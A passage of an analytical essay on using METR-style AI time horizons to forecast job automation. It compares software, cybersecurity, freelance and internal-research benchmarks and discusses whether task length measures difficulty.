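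The conversion from playing strength to hours is speculative, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but people could well have made the mistake. Some researchers at the time thought that solving chess would be an important step towards general AI. Progress in chess didn't carry over quickly even to other games. Computers surpassed the best chess players in 1997, but didn't surpass the best Go players until 2016 or the best poker players until 2017 to 2019.

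There is good reason to expect more transfer today, because the language models that METR tests on software can also draft contracts and answer science questions, whereas a chess program could only play chess. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about electronic calculators, which replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. Current AI systems already have some of the general skills that let people change occupations.

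However, general skills don't make a model equally good at everything, so the model with the longest software horizon is not necessarily the best one for other work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra leads overall with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. It scores 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on GDPx, a test of work in 11 fields, despite doing badly at software engineering.

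### Time horizons in cybersecurity

Newer time-horizon studies outside METR's software work have mostly dealt with cybersecurity. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks and found that horizons doubled about every five months. The best models had a horizon of six minutes, while the best horizons on METR's suite at the time were around 100 minutes.

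Much of that difference may come from how the human times were measured. Many of the tasks came from competitions, and Peters relied heavily on the time of the fastest entrant, often a team, whereas METR uses its contractors' typical times. If the fastest team needs six minutes for a task that takes an ordinary professional an hour, using the team's time by itself makes the horizon ten times shorter.

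A later study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, involved ten professional security experts. It found that time horizons for offensive cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about three hours, two doublings below its 12 hours on METR's suite. The true gap is probably smaller, because the study limited each attempt to two million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, while METR gives models enough computing power that more would hardly improve their results.

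The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the closest comparison of growth rates, using cyber tasks. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks, used expert estimates for the rest, and measured time horizons at 80% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over the same period.

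AISI's previous estimate, made only three months earlier, was eight months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than even the faster trend predicted. On every attempt, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so the tasks could no longer be used to measure its limit. Growth in cybersecurity is therefore at least roughly as fast as in software. This is weak evidence about law or accounting, because hacking involves a lot of programming and METR's suite includes hacking tasks.

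### Tests made from other kinds of work

OpenAI's GDPval takes tasks from many occupations. Mazeika and colleagues describe its results as close to human parity on work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. They consider this evidence that AI can help with a job, but not evidence that it can carry out whole projects.

Kan and colleagues object that GDPval chooses its fields by their share of the economy or by O*NET's classification. They built GDPx to test AI where it is most valuable, so they included chip design and quantitative trading and left out government and real estate. Their selection makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but a forecast about occupations needs GDPval's broader one.

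The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole projects. Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of past work from freelancers. Each sample included the client's brief, the input files, the finished product, the hours worked and the price. The final set has 240 projects in areas such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. Three evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good.

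When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Eight months later, the figure had risen to 16 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

The next table converts these results into rough horizons using METR's shortcut for benchmarks with a single overall score. This assumes that the slope equals METR's average and that project lengths follow a log-normal distribution with the published mean and median.

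| | Best score on the Remote Labor Index | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 5 minutes |
| June 2026 | 16% | 1 hour |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 7 hours |

In October 2025, the implied horizon for freelance projects was more than 40 times shorter than the 3.6 hours that METR measured for GPT-5 on software. By November 2026, it was about six times shorter than the 40 hours reported for software. By these figures, the freelance horizon doubled every two months, and its lag behind software fell from about 20 months to nine. This is the best evidence so far that a field with a short horizon can catch up with software.

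The exact figures are not very reliable. METR warns that the shortcut can be far off when the horizon is much shorter than the typical task, as it was here in 2025. Some of the growth also came from giving the agents better resources, as well as from better models. At launch, running a model on each project could cost no more than $30, according to Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*. In the tests that The Decoder describes, agents had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing time, and a second agent that criticised their work as a demanding client would.

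The gap also depends on the model. Anthropic's table gives GPT-6 Astra about 21 percent, which implies a horizon of an hour and 40 minutes. Faisal lists it among the models with a 40-hour horizon on software, which is still about 24 times as long.

### Whether longer projects fail more often

The implied horizons also depend on the assumption that agents fail more often on longer freelance projects, and the evidence for this is only indirect. Neurohive reports a correlation of 0.785 between a project's price and its duration, both on logarithmic scales, so the prices of completed projects roughly indicate whether the agents completed the shorter ones. At launch, the best agent finished 2.5 percent of the projects but earned 1.2 percent of their total value. For each of the other five agents, the share of total value earned was also less than half the share of projects finished.

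This suggests that agents did better on cheaper, shorter work, but a few very expensive projects raise the average price to $633. The best agent's six or so successes averaged about $290, which is above the median project price of $200. Price may also be a bad guide to difficulty. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relation between a job's price and whether o1 could do it.

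Success depended more visibly on the kind of work. Most of the early successes were in audio, images, writing and collecting data from websites. Agents also did well on interactive charts, which they could produce with code. They often failed at work that has to be checked by eye, such as architecture or game development. One common fault was a house whose appearance changed from one 3D view to the next. Some agents also delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

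Gains in software may spread first to work that an agent can turn into programming. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) gives the example of 3D content, which agents now create by writing programs for modelling software and game engines. A designer's job could change quickly in this way even if AI never learned to use a mouse well. Interviewing a client can't be turned into programming like this. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves dealing with clients or working in a team, so even a perfect score on it would not show that AI can tutor or manage projects.

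### Physical work

Nursing and management are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and METR says its nine benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of both. AI tests cover work similar to a nurse's notes and schedules, but not moving a patient or inserting a drip. Epoch AI estimates that most tasks in the US economy can't be done remotely, and a software time horizon is almost no help in predicting when machines will be able to do those tasks.

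A time horizon may also mean something different for physical tasks. METR counts an hour of driving without an intervention as success on a one-hour task. If drivers intervene once every 100 minutes on average and the risk is constant, the 50% horizon is 100 × ln 2, or about 69 minutes. The second hour of a drive is no harder than the first, and doesn't depend on it the way later repairs to a program depend on earlier ones. The horizon for driving is therefore just another way to express the error rate, and a longer one means safer driving rather than the ability to take on more complex journeys.

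For robot arms, METR had 18 tasks and used the length of the demonstrations as the human time. Human time may be a poor measure of difficulty here, because a person can pick up a wet glass in a second using skills that may be much harder for a robot.

A forecaster can still use the method for the computer-based part of a physical job, provided the physical part still counts toward the job's total hours. Suppose a home care worker spends 15 percent of her hours on records and messages. Once AI time horizons are long enough to cover all of that work, 15 percent of the job could be automated, and longer horizons would not raise that share. The other 85 percent needs a separate forecast based on how well robots do the work. Assuming it will never be automated would be as much of a guess as assuming it has the same doubling time as software.

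## Whether test results hold in real work

Software and AI research are the best fields for checking whether test results hold in real work, because both the tests and the records of actual use cover them. The best models had a reported time horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026. Yet in October, agents at OpenAI working without help finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them.

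### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues scored the messiness of METR's longer test tasks, giving each task one point for every factor that applied from a list of 16, such as limited resources, a novel problem, or an environment that changes during the task. AI did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length, but it improved at a similar pace on both, with no sign of levelling off on the messier half.

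The messiness scores, however, averaged only 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Their result supports treating messiness as a fixed delay for moderately messy software work, but it can't show whether progress is as fast on work that would score 12. They also don't rule out a slower trend for the tasks in a software engineer's job.

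In a review of failed runs, 12 of 31 by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 involved repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no feedback on their progress and when they had to seek out information.

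### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests can confirm that code works, but the people who maintain a project also want it to be readable, documented and covered by tests of its own. METR compared the two standards in August 2025, using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, wrote code that passed the developers' own tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff reviewed its work by hand and found nothing that a maintainer could have added to the project without changes.

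The usual faults in the agent's work were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a change that had passed the tests, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task. So the agent's work could still save time, even though none of it was finished.

The time horizon predicted the pass rate fairly well in this comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, which on METR's average curve predicts a success rate of about 44 percent on tasks slightly longer than that. The actual pass rate of 38 percent was close, although a sample of 18 tasks leaves a margin of error of almost 20 points. The prediction failed only when METR required work that a maintainer would accept.

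METR (2025) had a larger study under way by November 2025, based on the open-source issues in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, after adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency (they accepted only about two-thirds of human-written changes that the projects had actually merged). Human contributors normally revise their code after a review, but the agents could not, so the study probably understates what agents could deliver with feedback.

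Halving a model's success rate has a moderate effect on a forecast. Suppose a model's code changes pass the tests on 70 percent of tasks and maintainers accept half of those changes, leaving a success rate of 35 percent. On METR's average curve, making the tasks 5.4 times as long would lower the success rate by the same amount. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that delays the forecast by about nine months. METR found some evidence that maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, which would make the delay grow, but it was less sure of this than of the gap between the two.

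### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, provides the most detailed field data on AI research. It covers how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents' success rate without human help roughly doubled between March and October on tasks of two to four hours, and rose faster on longer ones. The table compares those results with the success rates that METR's average curve predicts for a 40-hour horizon.

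| Human time for the task | Predicted from a 40-hour horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 91% | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 84% | 13% | 35% |

An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), explains how the company judged success between January and July. An AI agent classified the outcomes of tasks that researchers had delegated, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its graph that represented fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If the November report used a similar method, its successes and hours are both estimates, and it probably omits vague work whose outcome could not be established.

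Human help makes a large difference. In the September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, agents that finished 35 percent of such tasks alone would have finished more than 70 percent with help. This may explain why OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction.

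Success also depends on the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If the two kinds of task take about equally long, this gap is as large as METR's average curve predicts between tasks that differ 16-fold in length.

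### How fast the field horizon grew

OpenAI's success rates also give a rough time horizon for real work, but the estimate depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The next table uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, as typical task lengths. It estimates the horizon first with METR's average slope, then with a slope calculated from each month's two success rates.

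| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, METR's slope | 40 minutes | 2 hours 33 minutes | 3.6 months |
| 50% horizon, slope from OpenAI's data | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, METR's slope | 8 minutes | 31 minutes | 3.6 months |
| 80% horizon, slope from OpenAI's data | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the field horizon was 16 to 18 times shorter than the reported 40 hours. That gap is about four doublings, or about 15 months at METR's pace. The field horizon grew as fast as METR's, or nearly so. These figures are consistent with forecasts that treat the difficulty of real work as a fixed delay.

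The 80% horizon is much less certain, because agents were far below 80% success in both groups of tasks, and extending a line through two points that far is little better than a guess. The estimated 80% horizon hardly grew between March and October. Success rose by almost the same number of points in both groups, as Mertens and colleagues would expect, which flattened the curve and put the 80% horizon further below the 50% one.

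All of these growth rates assume that researchers delegated similar tasks in both months, but they didn't. A change in the mix of tasks can raise the success rate even if agents don't improve. As a hypothetical example, suppose agents consistently succeed at 60 percent of tidy two-to-four-hour tasks and 10 percent of messy ones. If the tidy share of delegated tasks rises from 26 to 72 percent, overall success rises from 23 to 46 percent.

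That is an extreme case, and the September report suggests that researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on. If those tasks were harder than older requests of the same length, OpenAI's figures understate how much the agents improved. But researchers presumably also learned which requests agents handle well, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody can separate these effects without knowing more about the tasks.

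Anthropic's measure is less exposed to this problem because it is a share of the company's AI research and development work, weighted by human working time. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, which is easier than finishing the task alone. Some of the ratings also come from Claude itself.

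### Naam's comparison

Naam argues against METR's chart using OpenAI's data and similar figures that Google has begun to publish in its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, benchmark results suggest a horizon 33 times as long as the model's horizon in internal work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. The trend in the original *AI 2027* scenario gives ratios of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

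Naam also compares the companies' field horizons with the 26.7-hour benchmark horizon of the best models available anywhere on 1 September, which gives ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. These ratios imply field horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are better evidence about the effect of the setting, because they compare each model with itself. The larger ratios also include the difference between the best models and the ones the two companies were using.

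His method converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into benchmark horizons, which is a weakness because GPT-6 Astra's lead on that index doesn't extend to software engineering. Converting its overall score therefore probably exaggerates its software horizon. The 80% horizon of 26.7 hours also looks too high. At METR's usual ratio between 80% and 50% horizons, it implies a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, over three times the working week reported in November. Starting from a 50% horizon of one working week instead gives an 80% horizon of eight hours and lowers the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to 40, which is still a large gap.

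Impossible tasks are a more serious problem when comparing 80% time horizons. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or reproduce a result that was a fluke. METR tries to remove such tasks from its tests, but they still come up in real work. The table shows how much impossible tasks would shorten a field horizon if the agent followed METR's average curve on all other tasks.

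| Share of tasks that nobody could complete | 50% horizon is shorter by a factor of | 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 1.8 | No 80% horizon exists |

If 15% of requests were impossible, a 33-fold gap would shrink to less than sevenfold. The share of impossible requests is unknown for both companies, and 15% may be too high for tasks with a clear outcome. But a small uncertainty about this share makes an 80% field horizon very hard to interpret, though it changes the 50% horizon little. Naam lists impossible tasks among the criticisms he answers, along with doubts about the index and the suggestion that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied.

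Which tasks researchers delegate could bias his ratios in either direction. Agents look better than they would on all research if researchers keep the hardest work for themselves. But researchers may also do the easy ten-minute jobs themselves because explaining them takes too long, which leaves agents only the awkward short tasks and makes them look worse. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes depends heavily on tasks of about that length, so this second effect could make it much too short.

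Some of the gap may also come from whose time METR and OpenAI measure. METR uses the times of newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. OpenAI says only that its durations are the time a human would take. If those are the times of OpenAI's own researchers, converting them to newcomers' times would remove much of a 33-fold difference.

Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown far more slowly than METR's trend matters more for forecasting than his ratios. An 80% horizon that starts at 12 minutes would reach eight hours in 19 months if it doubled every 3.6 months, but would take more than eight years if it doubled every 19 months, the slowest rate in the earlier table. The slow rate can't be dismissed, but four months of data on a changing set of tasks are weak evidence for it, especially when the 50% horizon appears to have grown quickly.

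### Tasks that call for judgment

Field records provide little evidence about work with no clear outcome. Models did badly at such work in the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The first result puts an upper limit on how often models succeed at this kind of work, but doesn't give a time horizon for it. If METR's staff had read 20 designs and rejected them all, the true success rate could still have been as high as 14 percent. The second result is more surprising, since judging one argument probably takes a person far less than 40 hours. Both failures fit Todd's worry about reinforcement learning on work where good rewards are hard to define. Sayash Kapoor, one of the critics of automatic scoring,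 welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results, but said researchers need to do much more of this work.

In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's own researchers similarly criticised the agents' research judgment and the amount of "AI slop", meaning careless machine-written work. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped to produce key insights about pretraining, the first stage of training a model, for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. This makes a permanent barrier seem less likely, although it doesn't by itself show good judgment, since a person still had to recognise which insights were worth using.

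### What a fair comparison would need

A company could answer many of these objections by drawing tasks at random from everything its researchers did in a month, including work they kept for themselves. It would give those tasks to a model METR has tested, running on the same agent software METR used. People who know the projects would do a sample of the tasks, which would replace estimated hours with measured ones and reveal which tasks are impossible. A few newcomers would also do some of them to connect the results to METR's scale. Reviewers would judge the work by the standard they apply to colleagues and record each time someone had to help. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to this, but it leaves out everything that happens inside an organisation.

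Measuring the trend also requires the tasks to stay the same. If a company saved each request together with the code as it stood that day, it could run the same requests on older and newer models. Changes in what researchers delegate would then not affect the result, though the company would have to keep the solutions out of its training data.

The sample wouldn't have to be very large. With 100 tasks of similar length and a success rate of 46 percent, the margin of error is about ten percentage points in either direction. On METR's average curve, an error of that size shifts a forecast by less than three months if horizons double every 3.6 months. Preserving the context would be harder, because an agent working on a saved request can't ask the researcher what she meant or learn what her team decided that morning.

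## Whether length is the right measure of difficulty

The forecasting formula relies on two assumptions about task length that measuring task times more accurately can't fix. One is that AI will master tasks in order of how long they take people. The other is that multiplying the length of tasks AI can do by a given factor always takes the same amount of time, so AI needs as long to get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks as from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

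METR chose human time over more familiar measures of difficulty, such as how few people can do a task. David Rein, a co-author of the original study, told the AXRP podcast that such measures leave out something important, because models could solve olympiad mathematics problems that almost nobody can solve, yet often failed at work only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR times people who already have the relevant expertise, so its measure mostly leaves out how much expertise a task requires. For example, multiplying two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, though far fewer people can do the second. Rein thinks the resulting measure may be close to the number of actions a task requires.

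### How well human time predicts success

Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all the models they tested on each task and compared the averages with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. Time explained about 80 percent of the variation in success (83 percent in one of the paper's charts), probably more than most other single properties of a task would.

The figure depends on METR's tasks spanning a very wide range of lengths, from one second to 30 hours, or almost 17 doublings. The middle 80 percent of tasks in the survey by Mertens and colleagues took between 30 minutes and 25 hours, which is less than six doublings. If METR's tasks covered only that range and the unexplained variation stayed the same, length would explain roughly a third of the variation. Length is therefore much more useful for distinguishing a file search from a week's programming than for ranking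 the tasks within an office job.

Tasks of equal length can also differ greatly in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalyses METR's results with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates how hard each question is and how able each student is. Moss judged that a straight line describes the relation between difficulty and the logarithm of task time decently, but the tasks were widely scattered around it. A sizable share were as hard for AI as typical tasks 22 times as long. If horizons double every 3.6 months, AI will master such a task 16 months later than its length suggests.

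Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that Moss had treated estimated human times as if they were measured. A task whose duration is badly underestimated looks unusually hard for its length, so the real scatter is probably smaller than it appears. But even with perfectly measured times, a forecast for one task could easily be off by months. These errors partly cancel out in a forecast for a whole occupation.

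### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption of equal steps in October 2026, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their main model also comes from item-response theory:

log-odds of success = α − β × θ

θ = f(log₂ t) + differences between tasks of the same length

Here α is a system's ability, θ is a task's difficulty, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how strongly difficulty reduces success. METR's method amounts to assuming that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer.

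They checked the result by repeatedly leaving out about a fifth of the 79 task families and predicting how the systems would do on the omitted families. The spline beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy scores. Most of the gain came from systems with METR horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest systems the two approaches gave nearly the same curves.

The spline is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises as tasks get longer. A system that could do typical three-minute software tasks therefore needed only a little more ability to do 30-minute ones, but much more to go from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones.

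Even if AI's ability rises at a steady rate, the horizon's doubling time is shorter where difficulty rises more slowly with task length, for the same reason as in the survey by Mertens and colleagues. Suppose, hypothetically, that difficulty rises only a fifth as much per doubling of task length between 2 and 30 minutes as it does elsewhere. A horizon that normally doubles every 3.6 months would cross that range in less than three months instead of 14.

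METR's published horizons show no such period of fast growth because METR fits a straight line, which averages the flat stretch with the steeper parts on either side. After rescaling, Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), so METR's horizons are close to ability scores converted to minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons match METR's less closely. In the invented example, the true doubling time for tasks longer than 30 minutes would be about a quarter longer than METR's average over tasks from two seconds to 40 hours.

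The fast growth of recent years does not depend on the flat stretch. When o1 came out in December 2024, it had a 39-minute horizon. Growth from there to 40 hours in November 2026 is a doubling about every four months, close to the reported 3.6 months.

The flat stretch matters more for short clerical tasks. A 40-hour horizon covers all of them at 50% success, but an employer may need 99%. On METR's average curve, a 40-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to a horizon of about 12 minutes at 99%. The formula implies that AI reached 99% on three-minute tasks in April 2026 and will reach it on 30-minute tasks in April 2027. If the two are about equally hard, AI would reach 99% on both at almost the same time. A clerk's phone calls, invoices and appointment letters would then become automatable together, and estimating a separate date for each would add little to the forecast.

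Clerical work may not have a flat stretch, however. METR's flat stretch may come partly from the time its baseliners spent reading instructions, and clerks who know their forms would not spend that time.

Difficulty may also rise more slowly or more steeply with task length in some ranges beyond 30 hours, where METR's older suite had no tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that a method that assumes a straight-line relationship would not detect these changes. Going from a 40-hour time horizon to a 160-hour one takes seven months at the current pace, but it would take 14 if each doubling of task length in that range added twice as much difficulty.

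### Whether any capability scale has meaningful intervals

Some critics go further and argue that no scale of AI capability has meaningful intervals. Ten centimetres is the same length on a child as on an adult. A higher score on an AI test usually means a better system, but ten extra points near the top may not represent the same improvement as ten near the bottom.

Time horizons may still have this problem. Although minutes are a real unit, they measure human work, and their relation to AI capability is unknown. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of a little under five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one release would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids this implausible result, but critics can still ask why the logarithm is the right choice. The time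 people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them, in which case exponential growth in horizons could reflect steady growth in capability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar weakness. It uses item-response theory to place systems on one scale, and the spacing between them depends on the curve assumed to relate ability to test scores. Another curve could fit about as well and space the systems differently. Researchers also tend to write new tests that challenge the latest models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the speed of progress.

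The best reply is that a forecast of when AI will manage a task doesn't need meaningful intervals. Let g be any function that always rises. Then

H(t) ≥ D exactly when g(H(t)) ≥ g(D)

An AI's time horizon passes a task's length on the same day whether length is measured in minutes, on a logarithmic scale or on any other scale that keeps tasks in the same order. A forecaster needs length to rank tasks roughly by difficulty and the trend in the horizon to be regular enough to extend. Whether both conditions hold is an empirical question, and the trend on METR's tasks has been regular.

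A trend that is straight on one scale of difficulty is curved on another, so two forecasters could agree about every past result and still get different dates by extending straight lines on different scales. The case for using the logarithm of the time tasks take humans is that the trend on that scale has stayed straight over many doublings, not that each doubling is the same amount of capability.

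The objection is stronger against claims about how much progress has sped up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports one such estimate, a 1.9-fold acceleration based on Anthropic's own benchmark index, AECI. METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but is uncertain about the cause. The estimate compares the slopes of two parts of the same scale, so stretching the scale at the top would change it. Stretching the scale would not change a forecast date for a 160-hour task that AI had already passed in testing.

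### Other ways to predict which tasks come next

Several other properties could put occupational tasks in order, but researchers have rarely compared them with length on the same tasks.

| Predictor | What a forecaster must know about the task | Comparison with human time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | How many actions a good solution takes | Better on one set of command-line tasks |
| Messiness | How many messy features it has | Explains part of what length leaves over |
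| Ease of checking | Whether a program or a clear standard can score the result | No direct test |
| Speed of feedback | How soon a mistake becomes visible | No direct test |
| Context | How many decisions depend on unwritten information | No direct test |
| Training data | How much recorded and scored work exists | No direct test |
| Cost | What an attempt and a check cost | No direct test |
| General ability score | Its difficulty on the same scale | Ranks AI systems, so it can't order tasks by itself |

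The measure of difficulty with the best evidence is the number of steps. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, eight models had average pass rates between 25 and 41 percent when the reference solution needed more than 20 commands, however long the task took people. With 6 to 10 commands, the averages reached up to 71 percent. Human time includes waiting, so compiling a large program can look like a long task even if it takes one command. However, most occupational tasks have no reference solution from which to count steps, and agents often solved the benchmark's tasks with quite different commands from those in the reference.

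Extra steps don't always make a task harder, either. *VADE* (2026), which describes a system for building test tasks from professional sources, reports that finance tasks with fewer than five scored items were easier, but that pass rates stayed between 33 and 40 percent as the number of items rose beyond that. The researchers also lengthened some tasks by adding steps that each used the previous result. In 12 runs on six of these tasks, the model that had built them got the main conclusion right every time. This can happen because extra steps barely lower pⁿ when p is close to 1.

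The theory linking difficulty to ease of checking is clearer than the theory linking it to length. Wei's "verifier's rule", which *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites, holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In METR's November tests, the models were poor at scoring philosophical arguments, which fits this rule. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is also harder to apply when success takes a long time to confirm, as with a new research direction. Fast feedback also helps an agent during a task. In two of the hardest tasks for their length in METR's original suite, the agent had to guess a hidden function while using queries sparingly.

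*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) turned these ideas into scores for 17,951 O*NET tasks. A language model gave zero to tasks that need a body, about 44 percent of the total. It rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight properties, including how easy the work is to check, how dense the feedback is, how much of the relevant information AI can observe, and how easily a computer can simulate the setting. Each task's score is its average rating, rescaled to a range of 0 to 100. Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76, and tax preparers scored 71.

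The scores can differ between tasks of the same length. A routine letter by a legal secretary and a strategic letter by a chief executive might each take 20 minutes, but they would score differently under the rating instructions. For a power plant operator's monitoring work, length is hard even to define. Operators still score fairly high despite doing little writing, because a computer can simulate much of their monitoring and check the outcome.

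Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink haven't tested whether AI first masters the tasks that score highly. Three language models gave similar ratings, but that agreement doesn't show the ratings are accurate. The eight properties overlap heavily (one common factor explains 69 percent of the variation), so the scores can't show whether ease of checking matters more than the other seven. One of the eight, the depth of the chain of decisions, is similar to length.

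Messiness has been more useful as a correction to length than as a replacement for it. On HCAST tasks, messiness scores explained about a quarter of the variation in success that remained after Kwa and colleagues accounted for length. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. Near 50% success, that is equivalent to making the task about one and a half times as long, which delays the forecast by two months at the faster pace. The researchers chose the 16 messiness factors partly because they expected them to trouble current models, so the correction may fit later models less well. People also disagree about what counts as messy. One of Rein's colleagues would call hardly any of METR's tasks messy, because a program scores them all.

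The evidence on context is mostly theoretical. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models a task as a series of decisions, some of which AI can't infer from what it already knows. If that share is ν and the task's size is E, the person has to supply an amount of information proportional to

ν × E

A project with 200 decisions might need 4 instructions if 2 percent of the decisions are novel, but 40 if 20 percent are. Two projects of equal length could therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to delegate. Forecasters who want to account for this would have to measure ν, the share of decisions that are novel, in real occupations.

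Training data could matter because companies can choose which tasks to improve. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe a model by Farboodi and colleagues in which tasks with frequent, checkable results produce better data. In the model, better data improves the AI, which leads to more use and more data. They also report that Meta has begun recording employees' keystrokes and screens to train agents. A forecaster could watch where companies collect such records, though a company may start with the tasks it already expects AI to learn.

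In METR's early tests, more than 80 percent of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost, so cost was not what limited which tasks AI could do. That may change on much longer tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also considers the cost of checking the work, and argues that a task can be automated safely only if both doing it and checking it are cheap enough. It illustrates the danger with thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects. These costs are more useful for deciding when a firm should hand a task to AI than for forecasting when AI will be able to do it.

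General ability scores are good at ranking AI systems. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) suggests that horizons may add little to benchmark accuracy, and the near-perfect match between METR's horizons and ability scores supports this. But the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of whole benchmarks, so a forecaster can't tell from a higher score whether payroll or contract review will be automated next.

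*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates each task's difficulty from models' results, then ties that scale to human completion times. This could replace some of the expensive work of timing people, but only for tasks that models have already attempted. For tasks that no AI has tried, forecasters need a measure that is available beforehand. Human completion time is still the only candidate whose relation to AI success has been measured and which has been estimated, however roughly, for thousands of occupational tasks.

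## Whether the trend will continue

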